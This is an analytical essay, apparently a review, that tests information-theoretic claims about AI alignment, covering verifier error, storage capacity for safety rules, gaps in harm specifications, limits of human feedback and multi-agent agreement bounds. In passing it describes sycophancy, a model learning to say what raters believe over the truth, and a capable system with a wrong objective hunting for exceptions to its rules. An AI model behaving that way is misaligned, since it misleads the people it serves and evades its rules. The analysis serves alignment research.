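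The quality of the verifier then becomes the limit. *Grounded Scaling* gives a lower bound on long-run reward in which the verifier's error can cost up to

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where C is the largest possible size of the reward and ε measures how far the verifier's distribution is from the truth. If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the guarantee is 0.2 lower than the average reward under the verifier's distribution. Halving this loss requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

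A verifier that learns from its own verdicts can drift. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met requirements that it had to infer from the conversation. They then trained it repeatedly on its own previous judgments. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers it judged stayed the same.

Li and colleagues recommend a fixed judge. This can stop the drift, but a judge that is a frozen copy of the original model has no information about the world beyond its training data. It can help restore what later versions have lost, but further progress depends on using existing information better or making new observations.

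A second experiment in the later version of Zenil's paper gives the clearest comparison. A program started with 8 binary digits of a sequence and tried to identify which of the 11,250 rules had generated it. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and 8 binary digits carry at most 8 bits. Over 14 rounds, the program added digits from one of three sources.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Sequences whose rule it identified |
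|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, where the program was most uncertain | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program's chosen rule matched every digit it had accepted, so measuring only this agreement could not have distinguished the failing loop from the successful ones.

Zhang and colleagues similarly report that language models that repeatedly revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems still depend on outside benchmarks.

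### What a deployed model receives

A system described as "closed-loop" can still take in outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a self-improvement cycle that runs without continuous human supervision, and that cycle can include web pages, simulators, verifiers and other models. In one method the paper cites, a scoring model chose which web pages to collect and reached over 95% of the best achievable performance while visiting 21% of the pages. The information in those pages came from outside the system, even though no person picked them.

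For the email assistant, the possible inputs include the following.

| Input | Example | When it adds no new information |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A client writes with a new address | The message only repeats what the assistant already has |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant searches the firm's files | It finds only text that it wrote earlier |
| Tool results | A calendar shows that a lawyer is away | The result follows from facts the assistant already has, though the tool may save work |
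| Consequences of actions | An email bounces | The assistant never receives the result |
| Stored notes | A note records what a client prefers | The note is the assistant's own guess |
| Feedback | A lawyer corrects a draft | The corrections come from a copy of the same model |
| Retraining | Developers add data from the past year | All the new data are the old model's output |

*RAG Collapse* describes the problem that arises when a model retrieves documents it wrote. As more AI-generated text appears online, a web search may therefore bring in less outside information than it seems to.

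The premise that a trained model is a closed system is reasonable for a model with frozen weights on a laptop that has no network connection or tools. Once the model has its prompt, its output depends only on the weights, the prompt and random numbers. If a football match took place after training and the prompt doesn't mention the score, the model can only guess it. But each new prompt can add information, so the premise holds only for a single answer. The premise is also reasonable for a training loop that uses only the model's own output, with no real data, outside feedback or independent verifier.

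A system can also be open about one subject and closed about another. Suppose the assistant writes small programs to sort email and receives an error message whenever one fails. The assistant may become very good at writing these programs because the messages carry information about them. But the messages carry almost no information about which clients the firm's partners consider most important, so the assistant is effectively closed on that question until it receives other evidence.

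## Checking claims that human values hold too much information

A system that keeps receiving evidence about what people want still has to store what it learns, and people still have to express what they want. Yao argues that safety rules contain more information than a network can store. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can convey everything there is to know about harm. Both claims compare quantities in bits, so we can estimate those quantities.

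### The missing sum in the storage argument

According to Yao's theorem, the incompressible information in a truly safe policy (a function that assigns an output to every input) exceeds the space any feasible network has for safety rules. In a three-sentence proof sketch, Yao argues that safety consists of many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and cultural taboos, which barely compress, and that a network can't memorise them all without losing general capability. Yao gives no figure for the size of the rules or the network.

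Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store by training small language models on random sequences. Random data have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them, and the improvement shows how many bits it has stored. As the datasets grew, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got 3.95 bits when they retrained every parameter of a small model.

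Other set-ups give lower figures. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This fell to 1 bit for facts seen 100 times instead of 1,000, and to about 0.7 bits when each parameter was four bits long. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a figure of 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 450 gigabytes. Suppose a large legal code has 50 million words, or about 300 million characters, and compresses to 2 bits per character. It would then take up 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes.

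| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Legal codes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 450 GB | 6,000 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 GB | 3,300 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 GB | 1,700 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 GB | 1,300 |
| Facts, with four-bit parameters | 0.7 | 88 GB | 1,200 |

The length of the code is an assumption, and the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion parameters. But even if the code were ten times longer and the capacity were a tenth of the lowest figure, the code would take up less than 9% of that capacity.

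A model's file size is a poor substitute for these measurements. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4 at about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. That is 30 bits per parameter, about eight times what Morris and colleagues found a model can memorise per parameter.

### What would fill the network

The storage claim holds only if the rules include much more than one country's law. Two hundred legal codes of the same size would take up 3% of the capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter and 17% at 0.7 bits.

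Facts about individuals would fill the model sooner. Its capacity of 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits allows 450 bits for each of 8 billion people, or about 40 words of compressed text. It could not memorise a longer description of what each living person wants.

Arbitrary exceptions could also add a lot of information to human values. Three million rules form 4.5 trillion pairs, so if every pair needed its own yes-or-no exception, unrelated to all the others, the exceptions alone would take 4.5 trillion bits. But nobody has written down trillions of exceptions. People settle most conflicts between rules by applying general principles, which make the rules compressible.

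Either addition also assumes that the system stores everything in its parameters. But a law firm's email assistant can instead look up a client's wishes when it writes to that client, just as a lawyer looks up a statute.

Yao's point about general capability has some force, because other knowledge competes for the same space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. But a single legal code would take up less than 0.1% of such a model's capacity, even at the lowest figure in the table.

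A model may fail to learn a rule even when it has room to store it. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each worth 26.4 bits, in a model's training examples. After supervised training, the model had stored on average 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A model with plenty of free space could therefore miss an obscure rule. This is a problem with the training data, which developers can address by repeating the rule more often.

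Yao also describes safety in incompatible ways. The storage theorem requires a safe policy that takes an enormous amount of information to describe. Elsewhere, Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept" and gives as an example of a safe policy a function that always outputs 0, which takes one line of code. The paper defines a policy as safe if none of its outputs is harmful, so a system that never does anything could qualify. The storage claim must therefore be about policies that are both safe and useful, but the theorem doesn't require usefulness.

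### The vanishing fraction of safe policies

Yao also argues that safe policies are extremely rare. If a system can represent N behaviours and only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. There are $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of m input bits, so the fraction is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 1 in 10<sup>308</sup> for m = 10.

The formula doesn't match Yao's definition of expressiveness, in which m is the number of inputs, not the number of bits in each. There are only $2^m$ yes-or-no functions on m inputs, which gives 1 in 1,024 for m = 10. The correction doesn't change the argument, since $2^m$ also becomes enormous as m grows.

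Allowing more than one safe policy doesn't change much either. Suppose a system chooses among four replies in 1,024 situations, and three of the four are acceptable in each. There are then about 10<sup>488</sup> safe policies, but they make up about one in 10<sup>128</sup> of all possible policies.

The weak step is inferring what training will find from the fraction of functions that are correct. For example, there are 810,000 possible additions of two three-digit numbers, and roughly 10<sup>2,600,000</sup> ways to assign each an answer between 200 and 1,998. Only one of these functions gets every answer right, and those that get 94% right are also a tiny fraction of the total. Yet when Tan and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,000 three-digit additions, its accuracy on other additions rose from 77% to about 94%. The number of possible functions was the same before and after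 training, so nobody could have predicted either accuracy from it.

Gyges explains this by the structure of the search. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could reach one from the other without building it from scratch. Likewise, training improves a model in small steps, and developers usually start from an existing model and data that people wrote. The size of the search space doesn't matter if some path through it improves the result at each step. Gyges does not conclude that AI is safe, and accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

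A better version of the counting argument considers only policies that fit the training data. Suppose the data give the right answer for 1,000 of 1,024 yes-or-no cases. More than 16 million policies match those answers, and only one of them is right on all of the other 24 cases. But as with Arvan's argument about infinitely many functions, we can't infer from the count alone how likely training is to select a bad policy. To estimate that, researchers have to test how models behave on cases the data don't cover.

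Yao also replies that rare failures matter more in capable systems. A capable system with the wrong objective would search for exceptions to its rules instead of coming across them by chance. This is a serious concern, but it depends on what objective the system has learned, which a count of policies can't determine.

### The same argument in terms of volume

Yao also treats each setting of a network's parameters as a point in space and argues that the safe points have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The proof measures how far a policy is from being unsafe and assumes that this margin changes continuously with the parameters. Any policy whose margin is larger than required therefore stays safe under small enough parameter changes, so it is surrounded by a small ball of safe points, which has positive volume. This contradicts the proof's conclusion unless no policy exceeds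 the required margin.

Yao's experiment also found a positive fraction. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% had a probability of causing harm below 1%. At that rate, random guessing would find one about every 270 tries. These policies were very simple, so the experiment gives little information about large networks, but it doesn't support a fraction of zero.

Even a target with zero volume can be easy to approach. Suppose training adjusts a number x to make (x − 3)² as small as possible, and each step halves the distance to 3. The point 3 has zero volume on the number line, but a search that starts at 4 is within a millionth of it after 20 steps. Yao rules this out with an axiom that training paths do not meet such sets, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

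Yao then extends the result from perfect safety to any small error rate. The proof requires every policy that meets a loose tolerance to also meet a stricter one, but only the reverse is true. In the example, only x = 3 has zero error, but every x between 2.99 and 3.01 is within 0.01 of 3, and that interval has positive length.

A related claim about verification also fails at realistic error rates. Yao proves that checking a policy with m-bit inputs is hard if the tolerated error rate is below $2^{-m}$, and argues that high-stakes uses require an error rate of at most one in a billion. But $2^{-m}$ is itself below one in a billion when m is 30 or more, so the theorem doesn't cover that requirement for systems with inputs of at least 30 bits.

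*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) has the same gap between counting and training. One of its main theorems, about a "randomly chosen network", is that almost all sufficiently complex networks are full of points where a small change causes a catastrophe, but developers don't deploy randomly chosen networks. The paper also cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail. These are evidence of fragility in trained models, but they don't show that every useful model must have them everywhere.

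### Young's gap

Young's argument is about specifications of any kind, including written rules and learned preferences. Let O be the true classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification. The theorem is

$$I(O;S) < H(O),$$

which means that some uncertainty about harm always remains. Young gives two reasons. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Perfect capture would mean that nothing was lacking, which is a contradiction.

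The first reason assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. A coin toss is external to the notebook where someone records it, but an accurate record contains the full 1 bit of information about it. A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), derives the strict inequality from the data processing inequality and the fact that harm is external. But both of these allow equality.

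In practice, though, no specification of harm is likely to be perfect, so it is reasonable to grant the gap and ask how large it is. Suppose we pick a case at random, and the specification gives the wrong verdict once in 1,000 cases. The uncertainty that remains is at most

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

The theorem is satisfied, and the verdict is right 999 times in 1,000. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the consequences of the one wrong verdict.

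Young proposes to measure alignment by the safety-capability ratio, I(O;S)/H(O), which runs from 0 to 1. A system with a lower ratio is supposed to be less aligned and more dangerous. Four specifications show why this measure doesn't work.

| Specification | Share of cases that are harmful | Gap in bits | Ratio | Harmful cases it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong verdict once in 1,000 cases of either kind | 50% | 0.011 | 0.99 | One in 1,000 |
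| Permits everything | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0 | All |
| Permits half of the harmless cases and nothing else | 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 | None |
| Reverses every correct verdict | 50% | 0 | 1 | All |

Mutual information measures only whether we could work out the truth from a specification's verdicts. The specification that reverses every verdict therefore gets a perfect score, because we could recover the truth by reversing them again. The cautious specification scores badly because it refuses many harmless actions, although it never permits a harmful one. The ratio also treats all harmful cases alike, so a rude reply counts as much as a death.

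Young's example of medical triage raises a different problem, a conflict between values. A hospital may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and doctors may disagree about which choice does less harm. More information could help a system predict what each doctor would choose, but even if the specification contained every doctor's opinion in full, someone would still have to decide whose judgment counts.

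Young's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Young recommends building systems that recognise uncertainty and act cautiously, and physically limiting a machine's speed, force and reach. The cautious specification in the table works this way. Young also plans to estimate the entropy of harm from disagreement between human annotators.

### Writing values out and pointing to them

Yao bases the case against alignment on a paradox: we use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for complex behaviour, but teaching a system to be safe requires examples that cover every context, and only a complete list of rules could supply them. The last step is wrong, because people can often judge an example without being able to state a rule. Most English speakers couldn't list the rules of grammar, but they can tell that "she go home yesterday" is a mistake, and language models have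 learned grammar from examples without a complete list of rules.

People can also specify a concept in fewer bits if a model has already learned it from text. Writing out a legal code takes 600 million bits on the assumptions above, while the instruction "follow the law of the country you are in" takes about 100. That instruction works only if the system already contains the law or can look it up. It therefore reduces the information people have to supply but not what the system has to store or retrieve, so the answer to Yao's storage theorem is still the sum.

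Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this difference exactly. They write C(T<sub>δ</sub>) for the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on task T, and C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) for the length when the program can use a trained model θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

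$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the shortest length needed. The team measured programs that adapt a model with training examples, extra parameters or a prompt. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance, not counting the model or standard software libraries.

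Pointing to an ability can still take a lot of information when the model already has it. With models that had only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text, the programs typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best performance. Post-training, the further training that follows, reduced this by several orders of magnitude.

### How little information post-training needs

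Two common kinds of post-training supply very different amounts of information. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example answers, so every word provides information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and often receives only one score for each.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from an AI company, uses the data processing inequality to limit how much information about the goal a model can get from the scores its answers receive in training. Each training update multiplies the direction that would make the model's answer more likely by a number for how much better the answer scored than expected. The direction depends only on the model and the answer, so only the number carries information about the goal. If the score is either right or wrong, it carries at most 1 bit per answer, and only about 0.08 bits if the model is already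 right 99% of the time.

One run in the report used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Each answer supplied at most one bit, so the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning used in these runs, because other kinds might extract more information from each answer.

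*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works so well when a single score may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Plausibly, the model already has most of the ability and the scores only select it. Experiments with very small updates support this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained only 13 new parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

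The starting score is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists 88% for the same model without training. Its results on a wider set of six mathematics benchmarks are more convincing. The average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full improvement. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems.

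A short update can still take a lot of evidence to find. The 26 bytes are only 208 bits, but the training run for the school problems scored four answers to each of 7,500 problems, three times over. Those 90,000 scores provided up to 90,000 bits of feedback.

Short updates also make a count of possibilities reassuring. There are at most 2<sup>208</sup> updates of 26 bytes, so it is unlikely that one of them does well on thousands of problems by luck. If the problems are independent and the original model has not seen them, a standard bound on the drop in accuracy from the training problems to new ones of the same kind is

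$$\sqrt{\frac{208\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2\times 7{,}500}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An update of several megabytes gives a bound above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Bridgewater (2026) applies this idea by first training a large update and then compressing what it learned into a few kilobytes.

Reinforcement learning has trouble supplying information that the model lacks. Tan and colleagues used supervised training and reinforcement learning to train the same small set of added parameters, and planted questions whose correct answers were secret codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. The model rarely or never guessed a code, so there were almost no correct answers to reward. Scores alone are therefore a poor way to teach a firm's arbitrary rule that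 no model would guess, but a written instruction or a few examples may be enough.

None of these experiments measured values. They used tasks with answers that researchers can score, such as mathematics, translation and following instructions. They also reported average performance, which can hide rare and serious failures. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. If a few bytes are enough to select good behaviour, the same might be true of bad behaviour.

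A short pointer may also pick out the wrong concept. Suppose a model has learned both "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes". Choosing between them takes only 1 bit, but an example provides that bit only if the rater is mistaken and the training signal still favours the truth. Even a million examples on which the rater is right would not show which of the two the model is following.

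## Checking claims from the limited capacity of human feedback

A model may be able to store everything people want, and may already store most of it, but people still have to convey what they want in a particular case. Cao argues that human feedback carries too little information for this, and that collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. The derivation needs only the data processing inequality and Fano's inequality, so we can trace the conclusion about labels step by step.

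### From values to a minimum loss

Suppose an email assistant has to reply to a client. Cao writes S for the visible context, here the client's email, and U for what the person in charge really wants. That person forms a judgment H and then expresses it as feedback Y, such as a rating or a correction. For a given context, each stage depends on the person's values only through the stage before:

$$U \to H \to Y.$$

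The assistant sees S and Y and chooses an action. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how badly the action fits U. The argument then has four steps:

1. Judgments can lose information about values, and feedback can lose information about judgments. Cao calls the most that H can carry about U the cognitive capacity, and the most that Y can carry about H the articulation capacity. By the data processing inequality, Y cannot carry more about U than the smaller of the two. The average of this limit over contexts is C.
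2. Take M possible sets of wishes, or value profiles, all equally likely whatever the context. Each has a suitable action that causes a loss of at most ε. An action that doesn't suit the profile causes a loss of at least ε + Δ.
3. Choosing an action now amounts to guessing the profile. By Fano's inequality, the chance of a wrong guess is at least 1 − (C + log 2)/log M.
4. Each wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, so the average loss R satisfies

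$$R \ge (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right),$$

or simply R ≥ 0 if the right-hand side is negative.

For example, let ε = 0 and Δ = 1, so the right action costs nothing and every other action is a complete failure. Let there be M = 2<sup>20</sup> profiles, about a million, and let the feedback carry at most C = 5 bits. In bits, log 2 is 1 and log M is 20, so

$$R \ge 1-\frac{5+1}{20} = 0.70.$$

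The assistant fails at least 70% of the time, however well its developers train it. A loss of 0.10 would require feedback carrying at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits.

Cao uses natural logarithms, so anyone who enters a capacity in bits has to convert the other terms to bits too. Leaving C at 5 while using natural logarithms for the other terms would give 0.59 instead of 0.70.

The true failure rate also depends on how the rater's answers provide the 5 bits. Suppose one rater always names which of 32 equal groups contains the profile. That answer carries 5 bits and leaves 32,768 possible profiles, so the assistant's guess is wrong 99.997% of the time. Another rater names the exact profile a quarter of the time and otherwise gives no answer. This also carries 5 bits on average, but the assistant is wrong only 75% of the time. The 70% floor holds for both raters but is close to the true failure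 rate only for the second.

### Asking about the same values again

Suppose the profile stays fixed and the assistant can ask about it several times before acting. If each answer carries at most 5 bits, m answers carry at most 5m bits, and the floor becomes 1 − (5m + 1)/20, or zero if that is negative. The last three columns of the table give the actual failure rate for different ways of using the answers.

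| Answers | Most bits | Floor | Each answer narrows the remaining profiles to one of 32 groups | The same question every time | Exact answer a quarter of the time, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 70% | 99.997% | 99.997% | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 45% | 99.9% | 99.997% | 56% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% | 97% | 99.997% | 42% |
| 4 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 99.997% | 32% |

After four answers the floor is zero, which means only that Fano's inequality no longer rules out success. Success is certain only if each answer splits the profiles that remain after the earlier ones. An assistant that asks the same question four times gets the same 5 bits each time, and the rater who usually stays silent has still told the assistant nothing in 32% of cases.

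If the target is fixed, the bound therefore limits how quickly people can convey what they want. At 5 bits per answer, conveying the 600-million-bit legal code from the storage calculation to an assistant with no knowledge of the law would take at least 120 million answers. That number is large but finite, and the assistant starts with some knowledge.

### When more labels can help

Cao's formula doesn't contain the number of labelled examples, and Cao concludes that more samples alone cannot lower the risk. This is correct in Cao's model because each example's target is drawn independently, and the assistant sees only the feedback for the current case when it acts. Feedback on earlier cases gives no information about the current target.

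Elsewhere in the paper, Cao shows that the limit on the information m examples can carry grows in proportion to m, so the total information does not run out. In that calculation, though, the information concerns m unrelated targets. Suppose you have to guess a number someone has just thought of. A record of their last thousand numbers is useless if they pick a new one at random each time, but a single entry is enough if they always pick the same one.

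What people want usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose 15 of the 20 bits describe a law firm's standing policies and the other 5 vary from case to case. The assistant can learn the 15 bits from past labels, which leaves 32 possible profiles for each new case. One 5-bit answer can then identify the right one, and the floor drops from 70% to zero. Anyone who argues that labels cannot help has to show that most of what people want is unrelated from one case to the next.

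Cao's theorem assumes that neither earlier feedback nor the context contains information about later cases, and there is good evidence that this assumption is false. Developers collect ratings during training, but when the finished model answers a new question, it usually has no rating for that answer. In Cao's formula, this means C = 0, and the floor for a million profiles becomes 95%. Yet Cao accepts that training on feedback has substantially improved how well models follow instructions, so earlier feedback or the context must contain information about later cases.

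A narrower version of the claim holds when raters' judgments don't reflect a distinction. Suppose raters can't detect the errors in some legal advice, so they approve careful and careless advice equally often. A million of these approvals would carry no information about whether the assistant should be careful, even if each one carried a full bit about politeness. Feedback from a specialist might supply the missing information.

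Cao also suggests that once training has extracted the useful information, further optimisation fits regularities in the feedback itself. This might explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The mathematics divides what a model has learned from its data into a part about people's values and a remainder, but it doesn't show when the remainder starts to grow or whether it does harm. Cao supports the explanation with other researchers' reports of sycophancy rather than an experiment.

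### Equal odds, separable options and an unmeasured capacity

The argument depends heavily on the premise that all profiles are equally likely. Suppose one profile has a probability of 90% and the other million or so share the remaining 10%. An assistant that always assumes the common profile fails only 10% of the time with no feedback at all, although M is still about a million. A pretrained model already treats many possible preferences as more likely than others. For example, after training on many letters, it assigns a low probability to a law firm wanting to insult its clients.

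Context helps in the same way. If the client's email leaves only 256 equally likely profiles, M is effectively 2<sup>8</sup> and the floor for a 5-bit answer drops to 25%. If it leaves 64, the floor is zero. Cao's proof excludes this case by choosing the profile independently of the context. The result is a minimax bound, so it applies to the hardest mixture of profiles, and people's actual wishes may be much easier to guess.

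The options must also be separable, meaning that an action that suits one profile is clearly worse for all the others. Cao gives rankings as an example, with the loss equal to the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, which takes 21.8 bits to specify. But two orders may differ in only one of the 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45, and the floor for a 5-bit answer is

$$\frac{1}{45}\left(1-\frac{6}{21.8}\right)\approx 0.016.$$

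The system is very likely to get the exact order wrong, but the theorem guarantees only that it gets at least 1.6% of the pairs wrong on average. A smaller set of orders that differ more from one another might raise this minimum, and Cao allows whoever makes the argument to search for the set that raises it most.

For a quantity on a continuous scale, the floor can be close to zero. Suppose U is how formal a reply should be, from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error. With evenly spaced profiles and a 5-bit answer, the highest floor that Cao's construction gives is about 0.0000025, at around 100 profiles. With a million profiles the floor is even lower, because neighbouring profiles are so close that confusing them adds very little loss. Complex values therefore give a high floor only if confusing one profile with another causes a large loss.

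Finally, nobody has measured C. The figure of 5 bits above is invented, and Cao lists measuring capacity as future work. A thumbs-up carries at most 1 bit. A written correction of 200 words takes about 2,400 bits to store at 2 bits per character. If even 1% of those bits were about the value profile, the floor in the main example would disappear. Cao expects thinking to be a narrower bottleneck than writing and cites research on the limits of human judgment, but doesn't estimate that bottleneck in bits. Cao also defines capacity for a particular distribution of values, so a measurement from one task or group of people might not apply to another.

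### Agreement among many agents

Cao's model has one person and one system. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much a group of people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. The group has N agents and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, the world can be in any of D states, and a function gives each state a score from 0 to 1.

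All agents would score a known state the same way, but they have different information and different starting beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs. They count as aligned when, for every objective, the expected scores of any two agents differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

Alignment in this sense means that the agents' estimates match. A lawyer, a secretary and an email assistant might all agree that a file is safe to send and all be wrong. The assistant might also agree that sending the file is harmful and send it anyway. Nayebi points out that the score can instead record whether a particular action is the best one, so that the agents agree on what to do. Even then, the theorems don't show that a system will take that action.

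Nayebi's most general result is that some sets of objectives, inputs and starting beliefs require

$$\Omega\left(MN^2\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

bits of communication, whatever method the agents use. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed constant times". The result covers agents with unlimited computing power, so faster computers would not help.

For 5 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression is 5 × 100 × 6.6, or about 3,300 bits. Unless the constant is huge, that is less than a page of text. With a thousand objectives, a thousand agents and a tolerance of 0.001, it is about 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. Nayebi reaches impossible amounts by considering one objective for every state of the world. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10<sup>30</sup> states, which require at least that many bits. But the number of bits grows only in proportion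 to M, the number of objectives. It grows exponentially with the number of features in this example because each added feature doubles the number of objectives.

Nayebi concludes that "encoding 'all human values' is inherently intractable" and recommends a small set of objectives that people can agree on. This conclusion holds only if human values consist of an enormous number of separate objectives. In the hard case behind the theorem, each objective has its own inputs, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. This resembles Cao's premise that every case has a new target. Real objectives overlap, and people who have agreed on what honesty requires have probably settled part of what privacy requires.

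### Counting the same message more than once

An earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), contains a proof in which each agent privately holds a random number and the score is the sum of all the numbers, suitably scaled. Any two agents need to exchange at least about log(1/ε) bits to agree on the sum. The proof adds up this minimum separately for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the factor of N<sup>2</sup>.

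But one message can serve many pairs. Suppose there are 100 agents and the tolerances ε and δ are both 0.01. The proof adds up 5.6 bits for each of the 4,950 pairs, or about 28,000 bits. Instead, 99 agents can each send their number, rounded to 14 bits, to the last agent, which adds them up and sends the total back to each of the others in 14 bits. The rounding errors shift the total by at most 0.003 on the scale of the score, so everyone's estimates agree to within 0.01. This takes 198 messages and 2,772 bits, a tenth of what the proof requires.

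The example in the proof therefore supports an amount of communication that grows roughly in proportion to N, because each agent has to reveal something about its own number. A different example might still require growth in proportion to N<sup>2</sup>. The dependence on M, on which Nayebi bases the advice to choose few objectives, is unaffected.

Nayebi also proves higher bounds for restricted kinds of communication. If the agents' beliefs must not end up much further apart than they began, log(1/ε) becomes ν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. Since ν is at most 1 here, in the example with a tolerance of 0.01 the term rises from 6.6 to at most 7.6.

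The other bound is much higher, because it includes the number of states:

$$\Omega\left(MN^2\left[D\nu+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right]\right).$$

It applies when each bit of a message can change the message's likelihood by only a limited factor and the agents reconcile their starting beliefs through a particular set of equations. For two agents, one objective and ν = 0.1, the expression equals about 400,000 bits with 20 yes-or-no features and about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits with 60.

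Agents that describe their beliefs more efficiently may need to exchange fewer bits. For example, if they know that the 60 features are independent, each agent can state its beliefs as 60 probabilities, which takes 600 bits at 10 bits each. The 2025 version also lists independent yes-or-no variables as a structure that makes the problem easier. So before applying the bound, a reader has to check whether describing people's beliefs takes a separate number for every state.

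In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said we should apply these results by avoiding in practice anything that is already inefficient for ideal agents. The principle is sound for a fixed problem, since real agents are less capable than ideal ones. But the theorems assume ideal agents facing the hardest problems, so ordinary agents with an easier problem may need far less communication than the bound.

### Bounds that come with a method

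Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible, by giving an algorithm. For each objective, it works as follows:

1. The agents take turns to announce their expected scores. A surprising announcement lets another agent rule out some states.
2. They continue until their beliefs are compatible with a single shared starting point, known as a common prior.
3. They adopt that common prior and keep exchanging estimates until these agree to within ε, using a protocol that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in 2005.

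The agents can rule out states only about ND times in total, and a surprising message may take about N steps to reach the right agent, so reaching a common prior takes at most about N<sup>2</sup>D messages. For all M objectives together, the number of messages is at most some fixed constant times

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{(\varepsilon\delta)^2}.$$

Nayebi obtains the same bound even when each agent reports only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to a shared reference value. Such a message carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, less than a third of the capacity in the worked example for Cao's bound. The agents succeed because they keep exchanging messages about the same question.

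Since a method reaches agreement with any required probability short of certainty, the lower bound sets a minimum amount of communication and does not show that agreement is impossible. The amount actually needed could be anywhere between the lower and upper bounds, which are far apart. For 5 objectives, 10 agents and ε = δ = 0.01, the second term of the upper bound is about 10<sup>17</sup> messages, while the general lower bound is about 3,300 bits. Nayebi calls the bounds close for the restricted protocols in which the amount of communication depends on D, but only up to a polynomial term in M, N, 1/ε and 1/δ, and that term is enormous in this example.

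Cao's floor has no comparable method. Cao does add an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, under which a model's true loss is at most its loss on the training data plus a penalty for how much it has learned from that data. The same capacity C limits the penalty, but with that limit in the formula, the penalty is at least √(C/2), with C in natural units. For 5 bits this is 1.32. Since the loss can never exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at any capacity above 2.9 bits.

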